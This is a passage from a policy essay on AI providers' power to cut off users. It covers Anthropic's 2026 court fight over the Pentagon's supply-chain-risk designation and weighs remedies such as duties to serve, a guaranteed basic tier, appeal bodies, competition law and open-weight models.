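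Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, under different procurement laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the military had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth finalised the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

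Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but she objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, replied in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that she had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy a different model, but it doesn't explain why the boot maker's accountants should have to buy a different one too.

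The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the department 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It gave little weight to what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

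On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

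The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. It planned to phase it out by the end of August but took until October because Claude was built into several of its systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report citing the BBC. One of those systems was Maven, the data company Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence. Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers, and the department has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Even so, one of the world's largest customers needed about seven months to replace a single company's models.

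His complaint about a veto deserves an answer despite the way he pursued it. Voters did not choose Amodei, and most people would not want a software executive to decide which lawful operations an army can carry out. A supplier that declines a job doesn't have that power as long as the army can hire another one. It would come much closer to having it if every frontier provider imposed the same limits, or if replacing its model took seven years.

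### Special terms for governments

Anthropic's Usage Policy lets the company write different rules for "certain governmental customers". A contract can tailor the restrictions to a customer's public mission and legal powers if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Before the dispute, Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. An ordinary subscriber who used Claude to break into a foreign government's computers would violate the policy.

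An army can lawfully do things that a citizen can't, so some difference in the rules makes sense. But the people a government uses the model against don't negotiate the contract and may never see it. The ordinary policy prohibits using Claude to help officials censor particular content or decide whom to investigate. The clause doesn't name any prohibition that Anthropic must keep, so how far a contract can loosen the policy depends largely on Anthropic's judgement.

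Providers also supervise governments much less closely than they supervise $20-a-month subscribers. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company has no technical means of enforcing its limits on military use. If an agency broke those limits, Anthropic would probably learn about it from a whistleblower or a journalist, as Microsoft did.

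### How a state could use the rule against opponents

Suppose a provider bans people for terrorism committed outside its service. In September 2025 Trump declared the loose left-wing movement antifa a domestic terrorist organisation, although American law has no procedure for designating domestic groups this way. An official could send the provider a list of supposed members and ask why they still have accounts. A different administration could do the same with a right-wing militia and its sympathisers.

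Under the narrow rule, the provider should reply that being on an official's list is not an offence, and ask for evidence of what each person did. Giving that reply could be expensive. Anthropic gave evidence in the California case that the measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so a provider has little financial reason to risk a government's anger over a few hundred activists. If it gave in quietly, the activists might receive a notice about a policy violation and never learn who had asked for the ban.

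Officials can also produce the evidence themselves, as hostile governments do against dissidents. If a prosecutor charged a campaign organiser with making threats, a 90-day suspension could last most of an election campaign. The government might have used the same company's model, under special terms, to find the organiser.

A use-only rule gives officials fewer grounds for requesting a cut-off, but they could still ask the provider to search a critic's chats for a violation. Whichever rule a provider adopts, it could publish how many cut-off requests it receives from each government and how many it grants. It should also tell users when an official has asked to have them cut off, unless a court forbids it.

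### Duties to serve

If AI providers had a common carrier's duty to serve everyone, Windsurf could probably have kept its access, and so could a Chinese-owned software firm in Singapore unless the government itself excluded it. Carriers can refuse dangerous cargo, so such a law could still allow bans for misuse.

The difficulty is that victims may sue a provider over what its model writes. A duty to sell for every legal purpose would also closely resemble the clause Hegseth demanded. If such a duty had been in force in February, Anthropic might have had no right to keep its two restrictions.

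An anti-discrimination law would be narrower. It would forbid providers to refuse customers for certain listed reasons, such as race, religion or perhaps political belief, but allow refusals for any other reason. In *White v. Square* (2019), California's Supreme Court let a bankruptcy lawyer sue the payment company Square over terms that excluded his profession, even though he had never opened an account. The court did not decide whether the state's civil rights law prohibits discrimination by occupation.

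A law that covered political belief might protect C from losing access over lawful posts, but it would not help A, because a stalking charge is not a belief. It would also be hard to enforce against a company whose contract lets it end access without a reason. C would need internal emails or a pattern of similar bans to prove that politics was the real motive.

American law generally lets businesses choose their customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court affirmed this right for private companies that are not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. This freedom can benefit the public. Microsoft used it to stop supporting surveillance, and Anthropic used it to resist the Pentagon. A law requiring providers to serve everyone would prevent refusals like these as well as unfair ones.

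### A guaranteed basic tier

Lawmakers could instead guarantee everyone a basic service and leave providers free to restrict the rest. Legal residents of the EU have a similar right to a basic payment account, which a bank can refuse only on limited grounds, such as when opening it would break the rules against money laundering. A basic chatbot could help a banned person write a job application or understand a medical letter without helping them find security flaws.

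Somebody would have to pay for the guaranteed basic access, and lawmakers would have to keep revising what counts as basic, since a model that seemed advanced two years ago may now be inadequate for many jobs. The guarantee would also protect some people who should lose access. A stalker, for example, needs no advanced abilities, so a right to the basic tier would restore nearly everything that justified closing the account. An exception for court orders would solve part of this problem, but victims would again have to wait for a court.

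### Outside appeals and competition law

An independent appeal body would help A, whose case depends on disputed facts. It would help a Chinese-owned company much less, because Anthropic may be applying its ownership rule correctly and the company's complaint is about the rule itself. Appeals can also be too slow for businesses. A settlement body under the DSA can take 90 days, whereas Windsurf had less than a week to find another source of Claude.

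Providers have a fair objection to binding appeals. If an outside body restores an account and the account's owner then uses the model to hurt someone, the victim will probably sue the provider. A law could protect providers from such lawsuits when they obey the body's decision, but the victim could then sue only the attacker.

Competition law deals with the shortage of suppliers more directly. Authorities can block a merger between two frontier providers, and they can act against rivals that agree to exclude the same customers. They can do much less about a company acting alone. American monopoly law would rarely apply to a company with 40% of a market, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court was reluctant to make even a monopolist deal with its rivals. A case can also take years, and a small firm may close before it ends.

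More competition would also make cut-offs less effective. If ten companies offered frontier models instead of three or four, a wrongly banned novelist would have more alternatives, but so would a banned ransomware gang. Some of the new companies would probably spend less on investigating misuse.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models limit providers' power without any new law or regulator. The best are not far behind the frontier, so a banned user who can run one loses some capability but not all access to AI. Open-weight models also protect users from a government that pressures a few large companies, since officials can't make a provider withdraw a model that people already have on their own computers.

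Publishing a model protects people from being cut off by its developer, but it protects malware writers too. An appeal body can examine the evidence about a person before restoring their access, while a developer can't choose who gets a published model, or take it back if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Publishing also doesn't protect the many people who have to rent the largest models, because a hosting company can still ban them.
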